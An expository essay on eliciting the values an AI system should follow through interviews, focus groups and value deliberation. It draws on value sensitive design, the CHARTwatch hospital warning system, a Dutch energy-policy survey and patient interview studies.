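# Interviews, focus groups and value deliberation as ways to identify the values an AI system should follow

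## What value elicitation is and how the three methods differ

Value elicitation is any procedure for getting people to state or show which values matter to them in a given setting. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems use it to learn what the people who will use a system or be affected by it want the system to respect. They may interview people one at a time, bring them together in focus groups or workshops, or have them deliberate over concrete scenarios.

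For example, CHARTwatch, an early warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, estimates every hour the risk that each patient will die or need intensive care. It uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs and laboratory results, and sorts patients into high, medium and low risk. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff use these results. When a patient is scored as high-risk, the ward's doctors and the charge nurse, who assigns the nurses on each shift, get an alert on their phones. Twice a day the charge nurses receive a list of all patients with their risk groups, and they try to match more experienced nurses with higher-risk patients. Once a day the palliative care team, whose work includes care at the end of life, receives the names of patients who have just become high-risk and asks their doctors whether a consultation would help.

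Someone had to decide how high a patient's risk score must be to trigger a phone alert. A lower threshold catches more patients in time but also interrupts staff needlessly more often. The CHARTwatch team used past data to tune their threshold, aiming for 40% of the patients who triggered an alert to deteriorate. Clinicians had asked for few false alarms and suggested two false alerts for each true one. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) reports a model that, at one threshold, catches 26.6% of deteriorations and raises roughly three false alerts for every true one. Better data may improve such forecasts, but it can't determine how many needless interruptions are acceptable to avoid missing one death. Patients and the nurses who respond to the alarms may well disagree about that.

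Several other decisions about CHARTwatch are of this kind. To spare the staff, the software sends no further alerts about a patient for 48 hours after an alert, and since March 2022 it has sent at most five per patient. When charge nurses assign experienced nurses to high-risk patients, fewer are left for everybody else. The daily list for palliative care can lead to conversations about dying. Healthy Debate (2021) quotes Jonathan Ailon, a palliative care doctor at the hospital, who discusses with such patients which treatments they would accept in intensive care and what quality of life they could expect. Some patients will be glad of the time to think, but others may not want to hear that a program has put them on a list. The hospital left it to each patient's own physicians to raise the prediction when they judged it appropriate. Another decision is how much the software may do alone.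 Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises an evaluation of a system that calls the hospital's rapid response team automatically.

### Values and stakeholders

Friedman, Kahn and Borning's *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* defines a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, with examples ranging from friendship and clean air to morning tea. For judging an AI system, it helps to define a value more narrowly as something a person or group considers important in life, such as privacy or fairness, and uses to judge what is acceptable. Developers learn little from a nurse saying that calm matters, but they can see how the nurse applies a value when the nurse calls the fourth alert of the night unacceptable because it pulls staff away from other patients.

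Values in this sense are not the same as ease of use. Friedman and colleagues borrow an example from the usability expert Jakob Nielsen, in which a program looks for fraud by asking unemployment benefit applicants many personal questions. Applicants might find the program easy to use and still object to it on privacy grounds.

They also hold that some values are universal but take very different forms. Inuit families in an igloo have no separate rooms, yet they have conventions that give them some privacy. A developer therefore learns almost nothing by asking patients whether privacy matters to them, since nearly everybody will say yes. A better question is whether a daughter may learn her father's risk score before he does. The definition of value elicitation includes the words "in a given setting" because questions need to be this specific.

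An AI system's stakeholders are the people who use it or its output (direct stakeholders) and the people its use affects who don't use it themselves (indirect stakeholders). Designers tend to forget indirect stakeholders. For example, Friedman and colleagues note that developers often designed computerised medical records for insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses, with too little regard for patients' privacy. With CHARTwatch, doctors and nurses are direct stakeholders, while patients and their families are mostly indirect ones. A nurse who becomes a patient on the same ward is both. Someone who uses a system every day, such as a junior nurse, may still have no say over it.

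If the term is taken literally, the indirect stakeholders of some systems include all of humanity. Friedman and colleagues therefore advise designers to prioritize people whom a system affects strongly and large groups whom it affects somewhat. They also want representatives or advocates to speak for people who cannot easily speak for themselves, such as young children. This matters for a system about deteriorating patients, many of whom will be too ill to sit through a workshop.

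The definition of value elicitation includes the values people show through their actions as well as those they state, because the two do not always match. For example, a doctor may ask for every possible warning and then mute the phone that delivers the warnings. Whether developers ought to follow the values they find is a separate question.

The distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders comes from value sensitive design, an approach that considers human values throughout the design of a technology. *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (2019) traces the approach to a 1996 publication by Batya Friedman. Designers who follow it carry out three kinds of investigation. In conceptual investigations, they work out who the stakeholders are, which values are at stake, and how to define words such as "trust". In empirical investigations, which include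 value elicitation, they use interviews, surveys, observation or experiments to learn how stakeholders understand values and weigh them against one another. In technical investigations, they study what existing mechanisms make easy or hard and how to build new ones that support the chosen values. For instance, blurring the picture in a video link between offices protects privacy but makes it harder for colleagues to see who is in.

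Designers move back and forth between the three. Friedman and colleagues describe an early web browser project in which the team began with the concept of informed consent and split it into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. The team then checked how well browsers' handling of cookies, the small files websites use to recognise a visitor, had met these criteria over five years, and redesigned the Mozilla browser to meet them better. Evaluations during that work led the team to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because users who must consent to every small thing may stop paying attention.

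### The three methods

In a value-oriented interview, an interviewer talks with one stakeholder. The interview is semi-structured, so the interviewer prepares questions but also follows up on the answers. The interviewer asks for a judgement (is it all right for the palliative care team to see this list?) and then for the reason behind it. Friedman and colleagues recommend asking "Why?" more than once. In their example, an elderly person dislikes a video system at home. Asked why, the person is willing to let the family know that there are visitors, but not who they are. Asked why again, the person says that there might be a new friend, who is none of the family's business. Friedman and colleagues also suggest asking about a hypothetical situation or an everyday event, because people cannot directly reflect on many of the concepts they hold. Each interview produces a transcript, and analysts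 group similar statements from the transcripts into themes.

A focus group brings a few people together with a moderator, who raises topics and lets the members respond to each other. It produces a record of the conversation, including who agreed with whom and who said nothing. In a value workshop, the participants also make something together, such as a map, a ranking or a specification of values. *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (2023) describes such a workshop for teams that build chatbots. The team and its stakeholders create three objects that embody the stakeholders' values and later guide the building of the chatbot.

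Value deliberation starts from a scenario with several options. For CHARTwatch, a facilitator might give a group of nurses, doctors and relatives three options: alert only the treating doctor, alert palliative care as well, or tell the patient straight away. The participants judge the options, discuss the values behind their judgements, and then judge the options again. This gives the facilitator judgements from before and after the discussion, as well as the discussion itself.

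In practice, the names of these methods overlap. *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI* (Long, Novak and Walsh, 2025) reviews several projects, including a Danish one on a phone app that tracks people with dementia. Participants included people with dementia, relatives, volunteers and local authorities. The organisers held deliberative workshops based on focus groups, so all of the group labels fit the project. It is safer to distinguish methods by whether participants answered alone, talked with others, made something, or judged the same options twice.

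### Criteria for comparing the methods

No method is best for every purpose, so comparing them requires specific criteria. Seven cover most of what developers could want.

The range of values found is the easiest to measure, and researchers often do this by counting themes. These counts can mislead, because analysts who separate trust in the software from trust in colleagues get a longer list from the same words, and ten interviews contain more talk than one group of ten people. Depth of reasons is harder to measure. It is how far participants get from "I don't like it" towards the reason behind the objection, as the elderly person did when asked "why" a second time.

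Willingness to disclose means whether people will say things that could embarrass or harm them. A nurse who ignores alerts at night might admit it to an outsider but not in front of the charge nurse. In *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) warn that some stakeholders may fall silent or be silenced during a design process, and they want organisers to respond to silence by stepping back and reopening the discussion.

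Exchange between stakeholders means that people with different stakes hear and answer each other. One-to-one interviews don't allow this unless the interviewer carries one person's argument to the next. A focus group made up only of nurses lets them answer each other, but no patient can reply. This criterion can conflict with disclosure, because a night nurse may stay quiet in front of the people needed for the exchange.

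Organisers can detect a change of view only if they ask the same question before and after the session. Deliberation includes this step by design, but an interviewer can also ask twice. A changed view is not necessarily a better one, because the participant may have learned something about other people's situation or may have given in to a senior colleague.

A comparison of how long interviews and focus groups take should count everyone's time. Eight one-hour interviews take eight hours of the participants' time and eight of the interviewer's. A single ninety-minute focus group with the same eight people takes twelve hours of the participants' time and an hour and a half of the moderator's. The focus group therefore saves the researchers time but takes more of the participants'. These totals exclude the work of finding a time when eight hospital employees are free, and of transcribing and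 analysing what they said.

Elicitation results are more useful to designers the further they go from naming a value towards specifying something an engineer can build. Aizenberg and van den Hoven describe this progression as a hierarchy. A value such as privacy leads to norms, which are properties the system should have, such as informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure. Each norm then leads to a design requirement. Informed consent, for example, might become a rule that the system processes no personal data until the person has explicitly agreed. These steps are not deductions, since privacy may call for other norms in another setting and stakeholders can dispute any step.

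For a warning system, that chain can end in a number. *From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that clinicians agree on an "alert budget" before anyone trains the model. In its example, software scores every patient in a 20-bed intensive care unit six times a day, producing 120 scores. If the staff will tolerate two alerts a day, no more than 1.7% of the scores may set one off. If they also want at least one in three alerts to be worth acting on, the precision must be at least 0.33. These limits give an engineer a more definite target than a statement such as "We value a calm ward."

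### Value lists and facilitators

Choosing one of the three methods does not determine whether participants see a list of values or who asks the questions. Value sensitive design allows for eliciting values with or without a list. *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (2024) notes strong support for eliciting values directly from a project's stakeholders, but also notes that the approach supplies a ready-made list. Friedman and colleagues' version has thirteen values, and they do not claim it is complete.

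Researchers use lists of values in different ways. In *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), which is about the standing instructions that companies give their chatbots, participants saw thirteen values and chose up to five as the most important for a topic. For *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026), an interview study, the researchers first identified which values were likely to matter and where they might conflict. They used the values to make an initial list for a design activity and the conflicts as interview prompts. Interviews, like questionnaires, can therefore use a pre-set list.

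Researchers choose who runs the interviews, just as they choose the list of questions. Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, interviewed nurses and doctors about a warning score at two Australian hospitals. Two researchers not employed by the hospital network conducted all the interviews, so that participants would see them as impartial, and used separate question guides for nurses and doctors. The interviews would still have been semi-structured if a colleague from the ward had conducted them with one guide for everybody.

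All this makes the methods hard to compare. Suppose one team interviews nurses without a list of values, another runs a workshop with a deck of value cards, and the workshop brings out more values. The cards may be the reason, rather than the workshop format. To compare the methods fairly, researchers need to give both groups the same list or none, use the same facilitators with the same instructions, assign similar people to each method, and sort both sets of answers by one scheme. The facilitator's job will still differ somewhat between methods, because an interviewer listens to one person while a moderator must also divide speaking time among eight.

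## What asking people can show about the values a system should follow

When a nurse tells an interviewer that she values her patients' privacy, she may be reporting a belief she already held or one she formed while answering. Developers need to know which is more likely, because it affects how much they can rely on her answer and which method they should use to get it. Even an accurate report of her values doesn't settle what the system should do.

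### Whether people report values or form them

The idea that people can report their values owes much to the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In his theory, values are goals that people pursue across situations, and each person ranks them by importance in an order that changes slowly. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) rely on that stability in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* when they advise policy-makers to look for the values behind people's choices. For example, town officials who know that residents support a subsidy for solar panels can use that for one decision, but if they also know whether residents care more about sustainability or about saving money, they can use that for the next decision too.

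If Schwartz is right, a questionnaire is a good way to find out what people value. One of his questionnaires describes imaginary people in a sentence or two each and asks respondents how much they resemble each one. It costs little, thousands of people can fill it in, and no interviewer is there to influence their answers. But developers can do little with the result. If the nurses at a hospital rank kindness first and obedience to rules near the bottom, an engineer still doesn't know whether the software should alert the palliative care team. Liscio and colleagues repeat the common criticism that value questionnaires are incomplete and ignore context.

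That criticism leads to a second view, that what a value means and how much it weighs depend on the situation. A man may hide his medical records from his employer, hand them to a stranger in an ambulance, and hesitate to show them to his daughter. If a questionnaire asks him to rank privacy against health in general, any answer will be wrong for at least one of these cases. Researchers who take this view want to question people in the place where the system will operate, give them a detailed scenario, or have them photograph moments from their week and explain the pictures.

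Taken strictly, though, this view makes elicitation useless. Developers could not use a nurse's opinion of an alert at three in the morning to predict her opinion of one at noon. The software will also be used in many situations that nobody asked about, so developers have to generalise, and they can only do so if people's values stay at least partly the same across situations.

The two views may be more compatible than they look. Friedman and colleagues observe that researchers find more agreement between cultures when they describe a value abstractly than when they describe it concretely. Something similar probably holds for one person in different situations. Schwartz could then be right that a nurse's general priorities are stable, while her judgements about particular alerts vary. Developers have to decide about particular alerts, so they should still ask nurses about them.

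Some evidence suggests that people hold on to their values under pressure. *Values and argumentation in collaborative design* describes four groups of four people who designed sustainable neighbourhoods together. When their values clashed during the meetings, the participants kept their values but renegotiated what the design proposals meant and looked for ways to make them compatible. This fits Schwartz's account, but the study covered only sixteen people in a few meetings, and people have other reasons for not backing down in front of a group. The result still suggests that organisers should record judgements about options separately from statements of value, because a discussion may change people's judgements without changing their values.

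A third view is that people form their values partly by discussing them. Liscio and colleagues cite a model of this kind by Kenter, Reed and Fazey, in which deliberation informs people and gives them room to reflect. A patient who has never heard of software that predicts deterioration probably has no settled view about it. If the patient's answer changes after an hour's discussion, the new answer may be the first one they have thought through. This is the best argument for value deliberation, but if the discussion helped to form the values, a different group or facilitator might have led to different ones. Organisers would have to run several groups separately to see whether they arrive at roughly the same values.

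### The discursive-psychology critique

Discursive psychologists study what people do with words, such as blaming, excusing and justifying, without assuming that talk gives access to an inner state. *Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk* (2024) applies this approach to interviews with designers. When the interviewer asked how values influenced their work, many justified their values by explaining where those values came from, but found it hard to describe how they affected their decisions. The article concludes that it may be a mistake to ask people to identify their values, since the answers may be a way of managing their identity in the interview.

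According to a Heriot-Watt University web page about this research, the interviews were about sustainability, and the designers talked about childhood experiences in nature and about eating more vegetarian food from a young age. Such stories make a concern for the environment look longstanding and reasonable, rather than like a personal bias. The page's main example is a vehicle designer who says that he really doesn't like cars and remembers riding his bike as a child in Yorkshire. This isn't a strong example, because the interviewer had asked how he came to focus on sustainability and whether it came from him, so he could hardly have answered without talking about himself. The designers who talked about their childhoods when asked about their decisions are better evidence.

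A transcript that shows a speaker justifying herself doesn't prove that she has no values behind the justification, because a true answer can also make a good impression. The designers' situation also encouraged self-defence, because they had to explain their own professional work and the question was abstract. A daughter who says whether she should see her father's risk score has a concrete case to judge and less to defend. The critique applies fully to a nurse who ignores alerts at night, because the nurse has a great deal to defend. Schwartz's evidence of stability doesn't refute the critique, since people can present themselves in the same way every time.

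Interviewers can address their own influence on what participants say. *Qualitative interviews in psychology* (Potter and Hepburn, 2005) criticises psychologists for, among other things, leaving the interviewer out of printed extracts, not saying how they set the interview up, and failing to treat it as an interaction. Anyone who elicits values could print each question next to its answer and say what participants knew about the study beforehand. Asking for a judgement about a specific decision before mentioning values, as value-oriented interviews do, should also help. Researchers who accept the whole critique would prefer recordings of ward staff arguing about a real alert, without a researcher prompting them. But colleagues are also an audience, and they often have more power over the speaker than an interviewer does.

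### From the values people hold to the values a system should follow

Even if interviews told developers exactly what every stakeholder values, that would not be enough to decide which values a system should follow. Friedman argues in *Value Sensitive Design* that values such as justice, human dignity and welfare have moral standing whether or not a particular person or group upholds them. Slavery doesn't become morally acceptable because a group believes in it and practises it. Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?* similarly distinguishes social acceptance from moral acceptability, and calls for critical scrutiny of what stakeholders value. For example, it would be wrong for hospital software to give patients who complain a lower priority, even if everybody at a hospital meeting agreed to that rule.

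The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2010 that value sensitive design offers no method for telling genuine moral values from "mere preferences, wishes, and whims" (quoted in Jacobs and Huldtgren, 2018, *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*). The slavery example shows why such a method matters. The claim about moral standing affects what designers build only if they sometimes overrule a group. They need grounds for doing so, and value sensitive design commits itself to no ethical theory that would supply them.

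Friedman and colleagues warn that facts do not entail values. They add that values depend substantively on the interests and desires of human beings within a culture, which is hard to reconcile with values whose standing does not depend on who upholds them. One can reconcile the two by saying that slavery harms the enslaved, whose interests count even if their owners deny it. But that is a moral argument about whose interests count, and interviewing the owners would not have produced it.

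Jacobs and Huldtgren point out that even if data showed that people everywhere hold a value, it would not follow that they should hold it. Friedman and colleagues, though, had already presented universality as an empirical claim, not a philosophical one. According to *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026), Friedman and her co-author David Hendry now give no definitive answer on whether universal values exist.

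Friedman and Hendry also reply to the main objection. According to Cociancig and Heuer, they consider moral discourse "rife with disagreement" and see the lack of a fixed theory as a form of adaptability, because designers can add the theory that suits their project. For example, *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes how Aimee van Wynsberghe added care ethics for healthcare robots, with attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness as the basic moral elements. But of the 37 studies Cociancig and Heuer reviewed that applied value sensitive design to AI, only two derived their values from an explicit ethical theory. A designer's choice of theory can also be as arbitrary as a stakeholder's choice of value.

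Jacobs and Huldtgren want designers to use middle-level principles, such as respect for autonomy. They argue that the most general theories are too indeterminate. An instruction to maximise happiness, for example, doesn't settle whom a hospital should alert. Reasoning from one case to the next is also flawed, because two cases are alike only in light of some principle. People who disagree about foundations can often agree on middle-level principles, as a utilitarian and a Kantian may both support respect for autonomy. Designers then specify the principle by saying who must do what, to whom and when. For a warning system like CHARTwatch, respect for autonomy might become a rule that physicians ask patients whether they want to hear a prediction before telling them.

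When two principles clash, designers have to weigh them against each other. Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge the criticism that people do this very differently. This is a serious weakness for a warning system, because the weighing is what the stakeholders disagree about. Respect for persons rules out giving lower priority to patients who complain, but it doesn't determine whether to accept two or three false alarms for each true one.

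Friedman and colleagues' account of UrbanSim contains another possible reply. UrbanSim is software that simulates how a city's land use, transport and environment may develop, so that residents and officials can debate plans. Its team committed to supporting a few values, including fairness and democracy, and kept these separate from residents' own values. Some residents wanted walkable neighbourhoods. Walking is harder to model than driving because the simulation needs a finer spatial scale, but the team's commitments gave it reasons to try. Fairness meant not privileging one way of travelling, and democracy meant answering questions that mattered to many residents. This approach works well for software that informs a debate, but a warning system has to act at some threshold, so it cannot serve every stakeholder's values at once. The team would also have to defend its choice of fairness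 and democracy to anyone who rejected them.

Stakeholders' answers remain relevant despite these replies. To get from what people value to what a system should do, developers need at least one moral premise, which they can state openly. One such premise is that people burdened by interruptions should have a say in how many there are. Combined with the finding that nurses will tolerate two false alerts for each true one, this premise gives developers an argument for a threshold, and others can dispute either the premise or the finding. Where several thresholds are morally acceptable, the preferences of staff and patients are a good reason for choosing one of them, so Jacobs and Huldtgren's view that the normative input should come from ethical theory seems too strict.

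The field has not settled what counts as success. In *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*, Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) list the approach's ethical underpinnings among its open questions. They suggest that researchers could evaluate the approach by whether its designs support moral values, or by whether stakeholders find the results more acceptable than those of standard design. A system could easily meet only one of these criteria.

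### When choices and reasons conflict

A stakeholder's choices may point to one set of values and their explanations of those choices to another. When the two conflict, Liscio and colleagues propose giving priority to the explanations. They start from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's claim that "valuing is deliberatively consequential", which means that somebody who values privacy, for example, is disposed to treat effects on privacy as reasons when deciding what to do. They infer that if a person has deliberated about values before choosing, those values will show up in the person's explanation of the choice.

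They tried this on a survey about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. In 2020, 1,376 people each divided 100 points among six policy options, and 876 of them explained at least one of their choices in writing. Annotators labelled the values in these explanations. Liscio and colleagues used the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. They treated a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 explanations for that option mentioned it. A value's score for one person is then the sum of the points that the person gave to the options for which the value is relevant:

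score(value) = Σ points(option) × relevance(value, option), where relevance is 1 or 0.

In one of their examples, a resident gives 30 points to leaving energy to the market, 20 each to three other options, 10 to letting the municipality take the lead, and none to storage. The middle column below shows the resulting scores. Suppose the resident then explains only the market option and mentions only leadership. Under the starting assumptions, cost-effectiveness and cooperation are also relevant to that option, and both outrank leadership. The rule treats this as a conflict and sets the relevance of both values to zero for this resident and this option, so each loses 30 points.

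| Value | Score from choices alone | Score after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 70 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 50 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 |

Participants' choices alone were not enough to identify their values here. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six options, so it ranked first or tied for first for every participant, however they distributed their points. Liscio and colleagues note that different sets of values can explain the same choice.

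However, the correction can only remove a value's relevance to an option, not add it, so a method meant to respect people's own reasons gives no credit for unusual ones. Only 13 explanations for the storage option mentioned cooperation, so the method initially treated cooperation as irrelevant to storage. A resident who supported storage for the sake of cooperation could lower the scores of other values but could not raise the score for cooperation.

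To test their methods, Liscio and colleagues had two evaluators read participants' choices and explanations and judge which of two values mattered more to each person. Both evaluators gave a judgement on 269 comparisons, and they agreed on only 122 (45%). On those 122, the best method, which combined several corrections, matched the evaluators 2.64 times as well as choices alone did. A method that ignored choices and counted the values in the explanations did almost as well. But the evaluators had read the explanations too, so methods that used the explanations would be expected to come closer to their judgements. Nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right.

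Liscio and colleagues would like software to ask people about conflicts between their choices and their explanations. A person could then correct the language model if it had misread their explanation, or reflect on the inconsistency if it was real. They used the existing annotations to simulate asking about misreadings. The software picked out the people whose choices and explanations diverged most and learned from the correct labels for their explanations. This improved the estimates no more than picking people at random. One reason may be that nearly everyone diverged. The average distance between a person's two rankings was 8, where a complete reversal would score 20. The software also tended to select people who had written little, so in many cases the apparent conflict was probably due to a lack of explanation.

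The theory is also weak when people don't mention a value they hold. Scheffler claims that people who value privacy will take it into account, but they may not write it down in a survey, especially if it seems too obvious to mention. Not all choices come from deliberation, either. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that people mostly reach moral judgements by intuition, in which case their reasons may come afterwards. Liscio and colleagues set this aside because they want to support deliberation and make participation legitimate, not to model how individuals decide. That aim is fair, but if Haidt is right about many of the participants, their explanations are poor evidence of why they chose as they did, and a rule that always prefers explanations to choices will often give the wrong result.

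People can also state a consideration and then give it no weight. In a dissertation on value-oriented technology design, Bednar found that participants largely ignored their own critical arguments and stayed optimistic about the technology they were analysing. By Scheffler's standard, they probably did not value what they had written down.

It is therefore unwise to automatically trust people's choices over their stated reasons, or the reverse. A doctor who asks for every warning and then mutes her phone may care less about warnings than she says, or she may have muted it because she had already received forty that night. An interviewer or facilitator can find out by changing the case and asking again, for example whether she would leave the phone on if it rang only twice a shift. Similarly, if a nurse objects on privacy grounds to the palliative care team's daily list, the interviewer can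 ask whether she would still object if the patients had agreed to be on it. If she would, privacy was not her only reason, and the interviewer should ask about the others.

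## Studies that used value-oriented interviews

A study based on value-oriented interviews begins with choosing participants and ends when analysts decide which values the answers express. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) describe techniques for each stage. They expect designers to pick the techniques that suit the project, so they don't combine them into a single script.

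### From a remark to a coded value

The team first chooses whom to interview by listing everyone the system might affect, then corrects the list after talking to some of them. Friedman and colleagues want a reason for each group the team includes or leaves out. Without this step, a team can easily miss people. For example, the designers of a phone app for bus passengers had to work out that bus drivers were among the most important people it affected. Employees with little power also need a way to speak without much risk. On a hospital ward, that might mean phoning a junior nurse after her shift, so that the charge nurse doesn't know who took part.

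Before writing questions, the team agrees on a working definition, a few sentences long, of each value it wants to study. The questions should be about something concrete, which is difficult when the system doesn't exist yet. In a project on protecting pacemakers and other heart implants from unauthorised access, researchers showed patients physical mock-ups of possible solutions, including a bracelet with the implant's password printed on it and a tattoo of the password in ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. The researchers kept the mock-ups rough to suggest that the designs could still change. Patients probably find it easier to reject something that looks unfinished.

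The main question is whether it is all right or not all right for the system to do a particular thing. The interviewer then asks why. If two values conflict, the interviewer can describe one person who likes a feature for one reason and another who prefers an alternative for a different reason, and ask whose view is closer to the participant's own.

Next, the interviewer varies the case. In a study of online public records, researchers asked people how comfortable they would be with searches by state, city, zip code, and so on, down to a home address or full name. Knowing where somebody becomes uncomfortable is more useful to a designer than a general statement in favour of privacy. The interviewer can also vary the participant's role. In a study of phone apps that let parents monitor teenagers, participants answered first as the parent of a monitored teenager, then as the parent of that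 teenager's friend, who might be overheard through the app.

Finally, analysts sort the answers with a coding manual, whose categories they base on both the answers and their own earlier thinking about the subject. Each category has a label, a definition and usually up to three sample answers. The manual for a study of webcams in a public plaza is 36 pages long and defines privacy as a person's claim to determine what others learn about them. It classifies one participant's remark about feeling a "property right" in their own image as an appeal to property, although many readers would take it for a complaint about privacy.

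The way interview answers are coded can matter a lot, as an invented exchange shows. Suppose a patient is on a ward that uses software like CHARTwatch. An interviewer asks her whether it is all right for the palliative care team to receive her name when the software scores her as high-risk. She says it isn't, and when asked why, she says, "They'd walk past my bed knowing something I don't." The interviewer then asks what she would think if her own doctor had told her about the prediction first. She says they could then put her on any list they liked.

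One analyst codes her objection as privacy, because she doesn't want other people to have information about her. A second analyst codes it as honesty, because in her last answer she stops minding who knows once she knows too. If her concern is privacy, the hospital should let fewer people see the list. If it is honesty, the same people can see it, but a doctor should talk to her first.

The second reading has better support here, but only because the interviewer varied the case. Her answer to the first "why" supported both readings equally well. The interviewer could have tested the privacy reading further by asking whether she would object if her doctor told her about the prediction and then sent her name to the team against her wishes.

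### Photographs and stories made by participants

In photo elicitation, participants help choose what an interview covers by taking photographs and then explaining them to the interviewer. Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche used this technique in three case studies published in 2009, one of them with homeless people, because they wanted to discover values in people's lives instead of starting from a list of values.

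When homeless participants take photographs for an interview, they decide which parts of their day to discuss, and the researcher has to ask what a picture shows and why it matters. A researcher who has never been homeless would otherwise have to guess what to ask about. Participants can also keep a subject out of the interview by not photographing it, which is easier than refusing to answer a direct question. But the researcher still sets the task and interprets what participants say about the pictures.

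Written stories can have a similar effect. Friedman and colleagues describe a project in which Woelfer and others asked homeless young people, and those who work with them, to write about how a mobile phone could help keep a homeless young person safe. One young man wrote that he would use his phone to record police officers who harassed him. A young woman wrote that a hitchhiker with a phone to her ear is less likely to be picked up by a "weirdo", which would be true even if the phone didn't work. Another young man disagreed with the premise, because someone who calls the police about a crime may be beaten up for it later. A phone designer writing interview questions probably wouldn't have thought to ask about any of this.

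Pommeranz and colleagues compared photo elicitation with two other ways of learning about people's values. Their six participants, three women and three men aged 24 to 53, spent a week photographing what was important to them. Each took at least ten pictures, half of them at work, and labelled them online in their own words. The researchers gave them no list or definition of values. The day before the interview, the participants filled in Schwartz's questionnaire, which asks how much they resemble various imaginary people. In the interview they explained their pictures, and the researcher interrupted as little as possible.

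To compare the results, the researchers matched the participants' words to the questionnaire's ten values, counting "fun" as hedonism and "work-life balance" as self-direction, for example. Most values appeared in all three sets of results, but the sets differed for every participant. A senior manager talked about results, recognition and pride, which the researchers read as achievement, but achievement was not among his important values on the questionnaire. Power ranked fourth on the questionnaire for a man who had just started his own business, but he mentioned nothing like it in his labels or his interview. Universalism, roughly concern for all people and for nature, was important to four participants according to the questionnaire, but only one of the six hinted at it when talking about daily life.

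The questionnaire may still have been right about universalism, because a person can care about people far away and have no occasion to photograph that concern in an ordinary week. A patient who wants hospital software to treat other patients fairly might also have nothing to photograph. Photographs are more useful for learning what a value means to somebody. The senior manager photographed a traffic jam and explained that he enjoyed being alone in the car with music after a busy day. Without his explanation, an analyst would be unlikely to code the picture as relaxation.

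The study is too small to rank the methods, and it was about working life, not an AI system. The researchers put the questionnaire after the photography so that it wouldn't influence the pictures, but it could still have influenced the interview a day later. Their more useful findings are about what participants found difficult. Four of the six had trouble with the questionnaire. They talked easily about what mattered at work but often could not connect it to a named value, so the researchers had to do that for them. Few mentioned trade-offs, though one man said he had given up a convenient commute for a job he enjoyed more.

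Photo elicitation also has a practical limit for AI developers. Nurses can't photograph an alert from software that their hospital hasn't installed, so developers who want opinions about a new system have to describe it or let people try it.

### Interviews about particular AI systems

Projects that follow value sensitive design closely are still rare in medical AI. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026) cites a review that screened 819 articles and found only nine that engaged meaningfully with the approach. More often, researchers ask stakeholders about a system's benefits and risks, without establishing which values lie behind the answers. Friedman and colleagues accept this as a starting point, because designers can trace benefits and harms back to values. This is easy when somebody complains of an invasion of privacy, but harder when somebody says that a robot would be good company, which could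 involve the person's wellbeing, their sense of identity or the robot's moral status.

*Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma* (Parsons, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 patients, 14 caregivers and 15 neurosurgeons about a model for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Half of patients die within about 9 to 16 months, even with treatment. Surgeons and researchers at Washington University in St. Louis are developing the model, which uses brain scans and other health data to predict how long and how well a patient will live. The interviewers first explained the model and gave its accuracy, which was 90% for life expectancy. Then they asked about the benefits and drawbacks of using it for prognosis and for decisions about surgery. Two coders independently coded every transcript and discussed their differences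 until they agreed.

Patients and caregivers tended to worry about different things than surgeons did. Five patients and seven caregivers feared that a prediction could take away a patient's hope, but only one surgeon mentioned this. Ten surgeons worried about the model's accuracy or whether it would apply to their patients. Five surgeons worried that surgeons would rely on it too much, but only one patient and two caregivers did.

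These counts show who mentioned a concern, and participants may have had concerns they didn't mention. Surgeons had less time to raise them because their interviews lasted half an hour, while the others lasted an hour. Five patients and six caregivers expressed reservations about the model being experimental, but no surgeons did. This may be only because the interviewers asked patients and caregivers, but not surgeons, whether they would feel differently about a well-established model.

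The individual explanations are more informative than the counts. One patient liked that a computer has no feelings. After her diagnosis she had become upset when thinking about her children, and she was afraid that doctors would soften the truth for her. A caregiver found the same lack of feeling "a bit cold". Merely counting how many people mentioned emotion would have made these two seem to agree. Another patient would not believe a computer's estimate of his life expectancy because he thought that only God knew the number of his days, an objection that better accuracy would not answer.

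Interviews can also bring up a concern that only one person has. One patient wondered whether companies might someday use the data to set health insurance rates. He wasn't very worried about it and had never experienced it, but his remark shows that the hospital should decide who may see the predictions. That question is no less important because only he raised it. A survey with fixed answers would have missed this concern unless its writers had already thought of insurance.

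Participants may say more about a system after using it. For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Yoo, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), 17 people in the United States with a diagnosis of depression tried a chatbot called Zenny during interviews of about an hour. Zenny ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed. Participants worked through up to four situations in random order: setting small goals, telling somebody they trust about their depression, leaving the house more often, and finding a new therapist. They could also ask their own questions. The interviewers asked for their impressions during the session and asked about concerns and possible harms at the end.

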